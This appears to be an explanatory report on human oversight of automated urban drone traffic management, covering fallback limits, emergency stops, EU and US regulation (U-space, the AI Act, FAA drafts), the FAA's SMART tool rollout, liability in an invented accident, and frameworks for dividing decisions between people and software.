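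A complete software failure sets a much lower limit on traffic. If each flight lasts ten minutes, 1,000 flights an hour means about 167 drones in the air at any moment. One coordinator who spent 90 seconds on each would need more than four hours to handle them all. If the drones had 20 minutes of battery left, the coordinator would have time for only 13. To keep no more than 13 drones in the air, the city would have to limit traffic to about 80 flights an hour, less than a tenth of what is planned.

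Recovery from a central software failure cannot depend on a person dealing with each drone. Every drone needs a fallback that works without that software, such as continuing to a listed landing site with its own collision avoidance switched on. The traffic limit should then depend on how many drones those landing sites can take, and the coordinator should handle only the few drones whose fallback fails.

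### Slowing or stopping the whole system

A coordinator who cannot prevent a collision in 20 seconds may still be able to prevent later ones. If three pairs of drones come too close within five minutes, in different districts and for no known reason, the coordinator does not have time to study each pair. But the coordinator can refuse new take-offs with a single decision, which is sensible whether the cause is a software fault, a jammer or a bad map.

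With 167 drones in the air and ten-minute flights, the available actions differ a great deal in speed and side effects:

| Action | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new take-offs | The number in the air halves in five minutes and reaches zero in ten | About 83 flights are held up for every five minutes of the stop |
| Halve everyone's speed | Two drones 800 m apart have 40 seconds instead of 20 | Flights take longer, batteries run down, and many winged drones cannot fly that slowly |
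| Close one district | Traffic leaves the area where the trouble is | Neighbouring districts become more crowded |
| Order every drone to land | The sky could clear within minutes | Landing sites may fill up, and drones converge on them |

Some of these actions work against each other. If the coordinator halves the drones' speed and also stops take-offs, the last drones need up to 20 minutes to land instead of ten. If the drones slow down and take-offs continue, the number in the air doubles to about 333. The software should therefore reduce take-offs automatically when the coordinator slows the drones.

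No trial with urban traffic has measured how well people make this kind of decision. The nearest evidence comes from the Rotterdam experiment on no-fly areas, in which most controllers preferred to steer drones one by one. Coordinators who can act on many drones at once will therefore probably need training to do so.

The command to stop must not pass through the software that may have failed. A separate transmitter could send a regular "all clear" signal, and the drones could treat its loss as an order to finish their flights and stay on the ground. Then even a coordinator with a blank screen could halt traffic by switching the signal off.

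Coordinators also have to be willing to stop take-offs. If doing so means a reprimand and angry calls from delivery companies, they will wait for proof that a stop is needed, and that proof may be a collision. An unnecessary five-minute stop delays some parcels. The system's operator should record such stops and learn from them without penalising the person who ordered them. It should also rehearse the restart, because releasing 83 delayed drones at once would recreate the crowding that the stop was meant to relieve.

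## What the law requires, and who is responsible

European law does not provide for a traffic coordinator, so a person in that job would have no legal power or duty to stop take-offs over a city. Binding rules generally specify little about what people must do while software manages drone traffic. Many assurances that a human will stay in charge come from drafts, guidance or political promises. The table below includes the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and SMART, an American scheduling tool for airline traffic.

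| Rule or statement | Status in late 2026 | What it says about people |
|---|---|---|
| U-space regulation | Binding in the EU | Gives duties to organisations; no person has to approve each flight |
| AI Act, Article 14 | In force, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest and not directly to aviation products | People must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system |
| EASA's specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal | Would adapt the AI Act's requirements to aviation |
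| EASA's AI concept paper | Draft guidance | Sorts AI by how much people hand over to it |
| FAA Parts 108 and 146 | Still drafts in mid-2026 | Drone companies would have to appoint supervisors |
| FAA's description of SMART | Statement by the agency | Software recommends and managers decide |
| US transportation secretary's assurances | Political promise | AI will not replace controllers |

### Duties under the U-space regulation

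Slides from EASA's *U-space workshop* (2023) describe U-space as a system of "multiple/shared responsibilities". The service provider also has to report safety incidents. None of the duties of states, providers, air traffic control units or drone operators requires a person to approve an individual flight authorisation.

The safety assessment treats U-space as a combination of procedures, equipment and skilled staff, so a provider cannot assess its software alone. The provider still has a lot of freedom to decide what its staff do. Member states could be stricter, because EASA notes that they may set their own conditions, including on how providers manage flight authorisations. They could probably use this power to require human review of certain requests, such as flights over large crowds.

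Under Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that wants to change its equipment, procedures or staffing must first assess whether the change is safe, and the aviation authority can review that assessment. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies the equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. An AI assistant for controllers would have to go through both processes, but neither regulation contains specific tests for machine learning.

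EASA is now writing such tests. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI to address the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA intends to amend the regulations on U-space, air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licences, among others. New licensing rules could, for example, require controllers to practise regularly without their AI assistant.

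EASA's AI concept paper guides developers but does not bind them. When a company calls its product "Level 2A", the label describes how the product and a person divide the work. It does not mean that anyone has approved the product.

### How far the AI Act's oversight rule reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

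Article 14 does not apply directly to aviation products. The Act sorts existing product laws into two lists. Products covered by the first list, such as toys and lifts, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The second list covers drones and their remote controls, among other products. For these, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves only a few articles in force, excluding Article 14. The original Act had a similar exclusion.

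The law is less clear about ground software. The second list mentions the civil aviation regulation only in connection with drones and the equipment that controls them, and a program that approves flights is neither. Software can also be high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive uses, but that list includes safety components in road traffic management and does not mention air traffic. Article 14 therefore does not seem to apply to flight authorisation software on this basis either.

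The Act affects aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amended the civil aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments added this duty to seven more articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, points out that the legislators called this change a technical correction.

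The Commission must take human oversight into account, but it can adapt the requirement to aviation instead of applying it as written. The existing aviation authorities remain in charge of approvals. The European Union has set no deadline for the aviation requirements, saying only that they will follow "in due course". For machinery, which the amendments moved to the second list, the Commission has to adopt corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

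This indirect route also leaves a gap. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But aviation rules only have to take into account the section that contains Article 14, which does not include Article 26. If the new aviation rules copied only that section, developers would have to build an override button, but service providers would not have to employ someone trained and authorised to press it. Controllers already need training and licences, but the staff of a drone service provider do not need a controller's licence.

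The indirect duty covers only AI that counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, software used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A program that forecasts demand for a corridor would probably be exempt, because the overlap test would still catch any double booking. A learned program that steers drones apart would count. Software that sorts alarms is a harder case. Its maker may sell it as a way to save staff time, but it should count too, because a coordinator cannot respond to an alarm that the software has hidden.

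The amendments may also help cities sooner by letting member states allow tests of AI systems on the second list in real conditions. To do so, a state must set up a framework, notify the Commission and follow aviation law. These tests could provide some of the evidence on urban traffic that simulations cannot.

### Whether the Act bans generative models

The AI Act does not ban large language models or other generative AI from safety-critical systems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that the Act currently rules them out because they can invent facts, but the Act's prohibitions cover other uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation and, under the 2026 amendments, making intimate images of people without their consent.

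The Act provides for developers building general-purpose models, such as large language models, into high-risk systems. It requires the developer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. A high-risk system that contains a language model must meet the same requirements for accuracy, robustness and oversight as any other. It may well fail them, but that has to be judged on the evidence for the particular system.

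For now, the practical advice to keep language models away from safety-critical tasks may still be sound. A language model was poor at keeping drones apart in tests by Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, and an authority would have good reason to reject it. But a developer with a better model and better evidence would not face a legal ban.

### What the American drafts ask of supervisors

In August 2025 the FAA proposed two sets of rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would govern the companies that fly the drones. Under Part 146, the FAA would certify automated data service providers, whose software shares flight plans and removes conflicts between them. The rules were still drafts in mid-2026, so the final duties may differ.

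Under the draft Part 108, a company would not need a licensed pilot for each drone. It would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

These supervisors would each work for one company and oversee only its drones. If drones from two companies came into conflict, each flight coordinator would be responsible only for their own company's drone. The companies would rely on the data service providers to prevent such conflicts before take-off. Nobody would have the city-wide view that researchers want to give a traffic coordinator.

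### SMART: software recommends, managers decide

The clearest recent example of a stated division of work between software and people concerns airline traffic flow, not drones. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports, and on 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 en route control centres. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, is developing SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

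SMART is "strategic" in the aviation sense, meaning that it plans hours, days or weeks ahead. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will build up. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained that it might find a bottleneck 45 days in advance and suggest moving some flights by five to ten minutes. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the aim is to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

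*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual control facilities. Local managers there decide whether to use the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

News reports are not always clear about who has the final say over the AI's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) cites a description in which controllers can heed or ignore them. But in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the FAA gives that choice to "local leadership". The difference matters because controllers have to handle the traffic produced by any schedule a manager accepts.

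The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between the launch and 10 November, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. It would be more useful to know how many recommendations the managers rejected, and why, because their review might be a formality if they accepted every one.

### The objections to SMART and the replies

Most critics accept that people should make the decisions but object to the way the FAA introduced its AI tool, SMART. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency in October to suspend it, because they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and what standards SMART would have to meet before the FAA expanded it. The FAA expanded SMART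 nationwide 50 days after launch, although the evaluation would have run until 20 December if it began at launch.

The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers (WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026)). Lawmakers had also heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days before, or not at all (FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

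In a separate letter, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate, among other things, why the FAA had started in some of the country's busiest airspace (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*). In November, after the expansion, lawmakers sent another letter requesting the validation data and the backup plan if SMART fails. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns (CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*).

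Duffy answered the October letter by saying that SMART is essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers will always control the airspace. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that better tools lead to better decisions. The main airline association also supports SMART, though its members would benefit directly from shorter delays. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO that he did not fear the software taking over but doubted it would do much about the controller shortage.

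The November letter also mentioned a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure that led to the halt, because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The timing alone is no evidence against that explanation. The FAA has been less forthcoming about testing and training. Its announcement of the expansion did not address either, and it told reporters that it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

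Duffy answered the fear that software will steer aircraft, but a bad schedule can still affect safety. Suppose SMART underestimates a storm and local managers accept its plan. Too many flights then head for the same sector, and the controllers there have less time to separate each one. They can hold traffic back only if they notice the problem early enough. The FAA would therefore need to show that SMART's forecasts are good and that managers can recognise a bad one.

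The rollout also shows that political promises guarantee little. In mid-September, Duffy said AI would enter the airspace in "a slow roll" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Eight weeks later, SMART covered every en route centre in the country. Duffy has been just as firm that AI will not replace controllers, and he may mean it, but a later secretary could disagree.

### One wrong approval, four parties

Lawmakers have asked who would be responsible if a SMART recommendation contributed to an accident (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). The same question applies to drone traffic, and an invented case shows how it might arise in a European city.

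A roofing firm emails a request to fly between 40 and 60 metres above the ground, at a site 40 metres above sea level. The service provider uses a language model from an outside supplier to turn such emails into flight plans. The model records the heights as metres above sea level, so the provider reserves the space from the ground to 20 metres up. But the firm's drone will fly between 80 and 100 metres above sea level, where a parcel drone already has a reservation. The overlap test finds no conflict, so the software approves the flight. The drones collide, and falling parts injure a pedestrian.

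| Party | What it could have done | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Roofing firm, the operator | Checked the heights before confirming the plan, and reacted to the traffic warning | The map said "40–60 m" without saying above what, and the warning came seconds before the collision |
| Service provider | Used fixed rules to compare each reserved height with the ground | The operator confirmed the plan |
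| Software supplier | Tested the model on both ways of giving height | The contract told the provider to check all heights |
| Supervisor at the provider | Noticed the error and withdrew the approval | The screen showed only that the flight had passed every check |

The pedestrian would probably claim against the drone operators first. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a drone has to compensate injured bystanders, up to a legal limit, even if nobody was negligent. The pedestrian could also claim against the supplier under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This claim would not require proof of negligence, but the pedestrian would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

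The roofing firm would try to recover its costs from the service provider. The U-space regulation requires providers to have arrangements to cover their liabilities, but Ramírez points out that how much the firm can claim depends largely on its contract with the provider. Suppose the firm has to pay the pedestrian €300,000 and the contract limits claims to one year's fees of €5,000. Unless a court sets that limit aside, the firm or its insurer bears the remaining €295,000. The provider may then recover its €5,000 from the supplier, leaving it with no loss.

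The supervisor would rarely have to compensate the pedestrian, because employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The supervisor would be at greater risk of dismissal or prosecution.

To settle any of these claims, a court would need the original email, the model's output, the software version, the map the operator confirmed and a record of what the supervisor saw. Aviation authorities decide which data U-space companies must record for performance monitoring, and should include these items. The contract with the supplier should also give the provider access to test results and advance notice of updates. The AI Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers does not seem to apply directly here, so the provider has to negotiate these terms itself.

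### Why a named person may have no control

The supervisor in this example had the authority to withdraw the approval and a button for doing so, which would look like human oversight in a safety document. But nobody had told her that the model confused heights, and nothing on her screen suggested a problem. To find the error, she would have had to open the email, compare it with the reservation and look up the height of the ground. If that takes two minutes, checking 600 requests an hour would require 20 supervisors.

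A company can make a supervisor responsible by adding a line to a job description, but the supervisor also needs the right information, enough time and a command that works to have control. Providing these costs more, so a company under pressure to save money may appoint a supervisor without them. If an accident follows, the supervisor is the obvious person to blame, and the faulty design or excessive workload may get less attention.

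Responsibility and control can be far apart even without AI. On 1 July 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Because of maintenance work, he had no conflict warning on his screen and the main telephone lines were down. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. A bereaved father killed the controller in 2004, so he never stood trial. A Swiss court later convicted several managers of the air navigation company of negligent homicide.

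SMART's local managers are in a better position than the drone supervisor because they often have hours to consider a recommendation, and rejecting it leaves the existing schedule in place. Whether they have real control depends on their training and on whether they can reject a recommendation without harming their careers, so the reports of retaliation matter even though they are unproven. A long chain of reviewers can also let errors through. The specialists in Washington may expect the command centre to catch an error, the command centre may rely on the local manager, and the manager may assume that two expert teams have already checked the recommendation.

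The law could reduce this problem by placing responsibility with whoever can change the conditions supervisors work under. In the drone example, the service provider chose the model, designed the screen and decided how many flights one supervisor would oversee. The provider should answer for errors that no supervisor could have caught under those conditions. The supervisor should answer only for mistakes she had the information and time to avoid, such as ignoring a clear warning.

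## Criteria for keeping a decision with a person

A service provider that is responsible for its supervisors' working conditions has to decide what those supervisors should do. Researchers have proposed ways of dividing work between people and machines since the 1950s. None of the main approaches is enough for a city on its own, but together they cover most of the necessary questions.

### Lists of what each does best

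In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the strengths of people and machines in a report on air navigation and traffic control. They thought people were better at recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement and remembering a lot of information for a long time, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

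Such a list is useful for a first division of the work. Testing half a million pairs of drones every second is clearly a job for a machine, while finding out whether a caller's emergency is real is usually a job for a person. But the list goes out of date quickly. Computers now store far more than any controller remembers, and machine-learning programs recognise many patterns better than people do.

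The list also compares abilities one task at a time. If software takes every task it does better, the person may spend all day waiting for a rare failure in traffic they have not been following. Adaptive automation, as in CODA, is one response. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the origins of adaptive automation and of attempts to classify an operator's mental state.

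Being better at a task does not give anyone the right to make the decisions that depend on it. An optimisation program may calculate the effect of a noise limit on delivery times better than any council, but the council should set the limit because residents can vote its members out.

### Levels of automation for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer picks a level of automation for each stage. On the paper's ten-level scale, the computer suggests one option at level 4 and carries it out at level 5 if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person.

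When a rescue helicopter needs a corridor, for example, software can find the drones inside it and calculate which way each should leave. A controller then decides whether to close the corridor, and software sends the orders. A single label for the whole task would not show that three of the four stages are highly automated while a person makes the decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore evaluate a division of work mainly by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

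David Kaber, who helped develop models of this kind, shares some of Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying them to complex systems. All three think the results depend on more than how a person processes information.

Other critics object that the scale treats control as a fixed quantity, so that the person loses whatever the machine gains. A coordinator who can clear a district with one command has both more automation and more control than one who has to telephone 40 drone operators.

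An autonomy level also gives little indication of when a person has to be ready. Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, match levels of air taxi autonomy to human roles. At the highest level, people have only "strategic oversight" or no involvement, yet the review also recommends giving operators at that level tools for adjusting a swarm quickly in an emergency. An operator who is needed within seconds has to follow the traffic at any level of autonomy.

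### What a controller should control over a city

Cognitive work analysis describes a job at several levels, from its purpose down to physical actions, before anyone decides who should do what. Lundberg, Arvola and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive work analysis in the conceptual design of first-of-a-kind systems*, applied it to urban drone traffic. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, then used six levels to examine what a controller should still control:

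| Level | Question | Example over a city |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Framing | What kind of situation is this? | A traffic conflict, or a danger to the crowd below |
| 5. Goals | What should the traffic system achieve? | Safe flights, fast deliveries, quiet streets |
| 4. Trade-offs | How much of one goal is worth giving up for another? | The noise that residents should accept for faster deliveries |
| 3. General plans | Which kind of solution fits? | No-fly areas, height layers or fixed routes |
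| 2. Implementation | How does the plan apply here? | The position and size of one no-fly area |
| 1. Physical control | What should this aircraft do now? | Turn left |

The study is part of Linköping University's *UTM CITY* project, which develops traffic concepts and a simulated city together so that the people affected can try them out. At a first workshop, four participants, three of whom worked with air traffic control, came up with 19 possible problems, from football matches to solar flares. They kept returning to "The Computer in Brussels", their name for a central system whose instructions they would have to follow.

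The researchers then simulated two delivery services whose routes crossed. In their original scenario, the controller resolved conflicts after the drones had taken off, so they moved this work to before the services started. The controller ran the simulation at high speed to see where conflicts would keep occurring, put no-fly areas around the two delivery hubs to keep other traffic out, and separated the crossing routes by height. This took 3 minutes and 23 seconds, which is far too long when drones are already in conflict in the air but very short for setting rules that would cover every later flight.

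Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius deliberately gave the controller no way to steer individual drones. They argue that someone who steers every drone has no time to plan, so a controller without this task is freer to make larger decisions. Janisch and colleagues' experiment at Rotterdam gives this some support, since all the dangerous encounters occurred under controllers who tried to steer drones one by one.

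The design of the software can also rule out decisions before anyone is on duty. If it lets drones fly freely and has no command for creating a fixed route, a controller cannot create one for an ambulance helicopter that needs it. A screen that shows conflicts between aircraft but not crowds below encourages the controller to solve conflicts, even if the greater danger is on the ground.

The researchers leave open whether a controller, a drone operator or the central system should weigh noise against fast deliveries. In a second workshop, five people with air traffic control experience noted that nobody had set a principle for deciding which flights get priority. The European priority for special operations now settles part of that question. The researchers have not tested the design in real traffic, and their detailed analysis covers a single simulated episode.

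### Oversight as a job

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) examine what people need to oversee an AI system that already has a task. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring the system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a supervisor is not enough.

The framework has three layers of oversight. In urban air traffic, real-time oversight would include a coordinator who stops take-offs. Systemic oversight would include an engineer who notices over a month that a program misjudges one type of drone, and retrains the program. Compliance oversight would include an official who suspends a program that no longer meets the rules.

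People can monitor a system only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, an understanding of the situation and the willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. The supervisor in the roofing firm's accident had the authority to withdraw the approval but lacked the information she needed to see that she should.

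The framework's air traffic example is a template filled in for conventional control, not a trial. Its AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast aircraft paths and suggest ways to avoid collisions. A controller can accept, change or override a suggestion, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or switch off a function that seems unreliable. Engineers can later replay an incident and trace a bad prediction to a cause such as a wrong wind estimate. Filling in the template exposed two weaknesses: an unclear division of responsibilities between controllers and supervisors, and controllers' heavy workload.

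Gaube and colleagues call infeasible oversight "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, because many organisations have backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft. That reasoning does not apply to drones over a dense city, where one coordinator could deal with only about 13 of 167 before their batteries ran out. The framework also leaves open a basic question for providers, which is when it is reasonable to make people responsible for oversight at all.

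### Seven tests for a decision

The tests below combine these approaches with work on operating conditions. None of the researchers proposed this combination, and nobody has tried it in a control room.

| Test | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Can someone specify a correct answer and check it? | Gaube and colleagues require detectable errors; Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius require ways to measure goals |
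| Operating conditions | Did the makers test the software for this case, and can the system detect when they did not? | Torens and Gupta, at the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the decision before it does harm? | A narrower form of the concern with wrong decisions in the model by Parasuraman and colleagues |
| Time | Can a person understand the case and act soon enough? | Controllers in the second workshop held by Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius |
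| Interests | Does the decision favour some people at others' expense? | The trade-off level in Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius |
| Accountability | Who must answer for the decision, and do they have the power to change it? | Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius; Gaube and colleagues |
| Remaining ability | After handing over this task, can the person still do the rest of the job? | Parasuraman and colleagues; Gaube and colleagues |

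The tests measure different things, so adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake. Interests and accountability determine who has the right to decide. Software is suited to decisions with checkable answers and familiar operating conditions, and a person is suited to decisions that allow enough time. Reversibility determines how much an error by either would matter.

Sometimes neither software nor a person is suited to making a decision in the moment. If false satellite signals put two drones on a collision course, the software may be operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and no coordinator can step in fast enough. Someone has to decide beforehand what drones should do when they can no longer trust their positions, and how many may fly at once, given that this response could fail.

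### Checking operating conditions during flight

The formal model in Torens and Gupta's monitoring method also records how operating conditions depend on one another. Engineers store the model in a format the car industry created for self-driving vehicles, and measure how much of the permitted range their test scenarios cover. If a learned program fails near a boundary, they can move the boundary inwards.

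For example, a program that keeps drones apart might have passed its tests in winds up to 12 m/s, but only up to 8 m/s for drones carrying more than 2 kg. The monitor must therefore track each drone's load as well as the wind speed. It must also start the switch to fixed rules early enough to finish before the wind exceeds the tested limit. If the wind is rising by 1 m/s every minute and switching all flights takes two minutes, the switch has to begin at 10 m/s to meet the 12 m/s limit.

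Tests can cover only a small part of the possible combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with three ranges each, such as light, moderate and strong wind, produce 59,049 combinations. A case may be within the limit for each condition even though nobody has tested that combination. The monitor can also have a bad sensor, or lack one for the condition that matters. A provider should therefore treat a clear reading from the monitor as a requirement for using a learned program, but not as proof that the program is safe.

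### The tests applied to eleven tasks

| Task | Checkable answer? | Tested conditions? | Reversible before harm? | Time for a person? | Trades interests? | Who decides, and who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a standard parcel flight | Yes | Yes | Yes, until take-off | Not at 600 an hour | No, the rules are set | Fixed rules; the service provider answers |
| Warn that a drone has left its volume | Yes | Yes, unless positions are false | Yes | No | No | Fixed rules; the service provider answers |
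| Keep two drones apart in the last 20 seconds | Yes | Not always | No | No | No | On-board software; the drone operators answer |
| Share scarce slots at rush hour | Safety yes, fairness no | Yes | Yes | Yes, when setting the rule | Yes | Lawmakers or the authority set the rule; software applies it |
| Close a corridor for a rescue helicopter | Partly | Usually | Mostly | A few minutes | Somewhat | The controller; software clears the drones |
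| Choose between two urgent medical flights | No | No | Perhaps not | Minutes | Yes | Someone with medical knowledge; hospitals agree a default |
| Allow a flight in a closed zone | No | Perhaps not | Yes, until take-off | Yes | Often | The body that closed the zone |
| Stop all take-offs | Not if the cause is unknown | Perhaps not | Yes | Sometimes | Little | Software or the coordinator, whichever acts first; the provider answers |
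| Reopen a district after satellite navigation fails | Partly | No | Only while few drones are flying | Yes | Yes | One named person for all providers |
| Put an updated AI program into service | Partly | Not for new kinds of case | Yes, if the old version stays ready | Weeks | Sometimes | The provider, with the authority's approval |
| Set noise limits and acceptable risk | No | Does not apply | Slowly | Months | Yes | The government, after hearing residents |

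Stopping drone traffic and restarting it need different rules because an unnecessary stop causes some delay, while an unjustified restart can put drones back into the danger that caused the stop. Software should therefore be able to stop traffic by itself, and to stop take-offs even on weak evidence. A person should approve the restart unless the cause is known and checks can confirm that it has gone.

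Some of the entries are debatable, and a provider that wants to save on staff has an incentive to interpret them in favour of automation. For example, it could claim that allocating slots involves no conflict of interests because a formula does it, even though someone had to choose the formula. The aviation authority should therefore review the provider's answers as well as the resulting division of work.

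The table has no column for a person's remaining ability because that depends on everything else they have handed over. A coordinator could give up any one of the routine tasks without much loss, but a coordinator who has given up all of them may no longer know the traffic well enough to decide when a district can reopen. One remedy is to leave the coordinator a task that software could also do, such as using a simulator to plan the no-fly areas for next week's football match. The coordinator would learn where flights meet, and other people could catch any mistakes before the drones took off.

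### Reopening a district after satellite navigation fails

In this invented case, drones over a district 4 km across lose their satellite positions at 14:00. Software stops take-offs and closes the district. Of the 31 drones inside, 30 leave or land safely using cameras and emergency plans, and one disappears. At 14:20 the satellite receivers seem to work normally again, and 60 flights are waiting to cross.

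The correct answer is easy to state: reopen the district if the signals are reliable and will stay that way. Software can collect evidence that they are reliable now, but none of it is complete:

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers report good accuracy | A jammer is still drowning out the signals | A spoofer is sending false ones |
| Receivers on four rooftops report their own known positions correctly | False signals are reaching those roofs | A transmitter is aimed elsewhere, or buildings block its signal |
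| A test drone's camera and satellite positions agree | False signals are affecting that route | The interference returns later |
| The radio authority has found no transmitter | Very little | The source has moved or is switched off |

A person has to judge the risk from a hidden transmitter, because no measurement at 14:20 can show what it will do at 14:30. The monitor for operating conditions cannot replace that judgment. If it relies on the accuracy the drones report, it will give the same all-clear for real signals and convincing false ones. The district should therefore reopen with fixed rules and wider spacing, and only for drones that can avoid each other without satellite positions.

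The missing drone is easier to assess. Its battery would have run out by 14:25, so after a five-minute wait it will no longer be a danger to other aircraft. It may still have hurt someone on the ground, so the coordinator should send people to look for it.

The decision to release the 60 drones is easier to reverse if the software releases them gradually. A drone flying at 15 m/s takes 267 seconds to cross the district. If the software releases one every 30 seconds, about nine will be in the district at any time, and the last will start after half an hour. If it releases all 60 together, a second failure would affect all of them.

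Waiting also has a cost. Suppose ten more minutes of measurements would show whether the interference is over. The wait would delay 60 flights by 600 minutes in total. If p is the chance that the signals fail again and L is the harm from a second failure, measured in minutes of delay, reopening now is better when

p × L < 600.

The authority has decided in advance to treat a failure with nine drones in the air as equal to 12,000 minutes of delay. A slow reopening, with nine drones, is then worthwhile if the chance of another failure is below 5%. A full reopening would put 60 drones in the air. If harm is proportional to the number of drones, a failure would then equal 80,000 minutes of delay, and the chance would have to be below 0.75%. If the coordinator estimates the chance at 3%, a slow reopening is justified but a full one is not.

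The 3% is a guess, because one incident is not enough to estimate a frequency reliably. The 12,000 minutes are a value judgement about how much danger to people on the ground is acceptable for the sake of deliveries. The authority should make that judgement, rather than a coordinator under pressure from angry customers.

The usual priority rule would make matters worse here because it would send a waiting blood delivery first, making that delivery the test flight. The coordinator should first send an empty drone over the river, then send the blood by drone if a van would take too long.

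A single person must decide when airspace reopens for all service providers. If each provider could reopen on its own, the boldest would win the waiting customers and the others would feel pressure to follow. Near an airport, someone in the air traffic control unit is the obvious choice because the unit already closes and reopens drone airspace there. Elsewhere, the state would have to appoint someone.

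The empty drone takes off at 14:25, and by 14:32 its camera and satellite positions have matched along the whole route. The rooftop receivers are still correct, but nobody has found the source. At 14:35 the coordinator allows one flight every 30 seconds and sets the software to close the district again if any independent position differs from the satellite position by more than 20 metres. If nobody could reach the coordinator, the district would stay closed and the blood would go by road.

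### Whether a person must be able to override every safety decision

Some people hold that humans should be able to intervene in every safety decision. In the air traffic example by Gaube and colleagues, controllers and supervisors can immediately override or ignore any AI recommendation, and the AI Act requires a similar power over high-risk systems. The main argument is that designers cannot foresee every failure. A person who sees a drone descending towards a crowd can order it to climb without knowing why it is descending. Engineers can also learn from overrides, because each one shows where a person and the software disagreed.

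In conventional air traffic control, a single authority is responsible for safety in each sector. Giving up the human veto would replace that working arrangement with a largely untested one.

For small drones, Kopardekar instead favours management by exception, with regulators keeping the authority to approve operations. People then control the system by setting its limits and authorising it. Supporters of this view can cite takeover times longer than the time left before a collision. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

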